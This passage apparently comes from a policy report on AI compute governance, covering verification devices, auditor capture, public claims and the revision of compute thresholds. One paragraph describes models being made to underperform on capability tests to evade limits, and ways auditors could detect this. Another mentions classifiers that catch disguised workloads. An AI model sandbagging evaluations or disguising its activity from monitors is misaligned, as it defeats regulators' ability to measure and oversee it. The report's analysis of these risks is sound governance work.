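Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power. The risk is most direct when a monitoring device can also enforce a rule, for example by disabling chips, because whoever controls the device could use it for other purposes. They would vet taps and sensors thoroughly, restrict what these devices can do, and require several parties to approve any enforcement action.

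AI Futures Project argues that compute limits are less open to political abuse than rules based on risk assessments. The same percentage applies to every frontier company, whereas a hostile government could pressure assessors to find one company's models unacceptably risky. This advantage is real but limited, because a cap on capabilities work still requires someone to decide what counts as capabilities work, and a government could push for a strict interpretation at one company and a lenient one at another. Publishing the reasons for difficult classifications would make such unequal treatment easier to notice.

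Companies can put pressure on auditors as well. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation of its models will create meaningful oversight. Competition between auditors can make the problem worse. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentator from the audit industry argues that careful auditors need protection from careless ones who undercut them. The commentator has a commercial interest in such protection, but the audit reforms in Gujarat support the argument, since auditors reported more truthfully when plants no longer chose and paid them.

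AI Futures Project proposes averaging the risk estimates of several assessors, giving each the same weight at every company. This would limit the harm one captured assessor could do. It would protect less well against pressure on all the assessors at once, for instance if they all hope for later work from the same few developers.

Public reports are a poor substitute for access. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 AI developers and found that readers could directly verify only 21 per cent using the information released alongside them. The claims concerned models' performance, safety and reliability, so the figure may not carry over to compute. But it suggests that publishing a percentage every two weeks would do little to reassure outsiders unless they trusted the auditor.

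### When to revise the rules

Any fixed rule gives developers time to adapt. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, compute grows fourfold between annual reviews and sixteenfold if reviews are two years apart. The EU's AI Act includes no automatic formula for updating its threshold.

A threshold formula that only tracked the growth of training runs could make coverage worse. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ operations and reviewing it periodically. By Anthropic's count, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 would have fallen below that threshold. Someone therefore has to weigh efficiency gains against budget growth when setting the threshold.

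Fixed review dates let developers plan and let outsiders know when they can submit evidence, but companies also know how long any loophole will last. Continuous revision shortens that period, but honest developers then can't be sure which rules will apply when a training run ends, and every change is another opportunity for lobbying. Revision alone may also achieve little, since the firms in He's simulation moved to the new limit.

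The AI Futures Project proposes adjusting compute limits as measured capabilities change. A company might respond by making its models underperform on tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks and by looking for signs that the company had trained it to do badly. But Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so the measurements would need frequent revision too.

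The think tank IFP proposes a conditional rule that would give companies incentives to move resources away from particular kinds of automated AI research only after those activities passed a threshold for severe risk. This avoids slowing useful work too early, and the law could be ready in advance. But the rule would depend heavily on one measurement, which gives companies a strong reason to stay just below the threshold.

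Different parts of a monitoring system can be updated on different schedules. Regulators could review legal duties once a year, or sooner if a highly capable model appeared below the compute threshold. They could update chip conversion ratios whenever an important new chip came into use, and refit classifiers whenever new ways of disguising workloads appeared. Changes to the threshold should normally apply only to training runs that haven't started, because a developer can't redesign a run it has already paid for.
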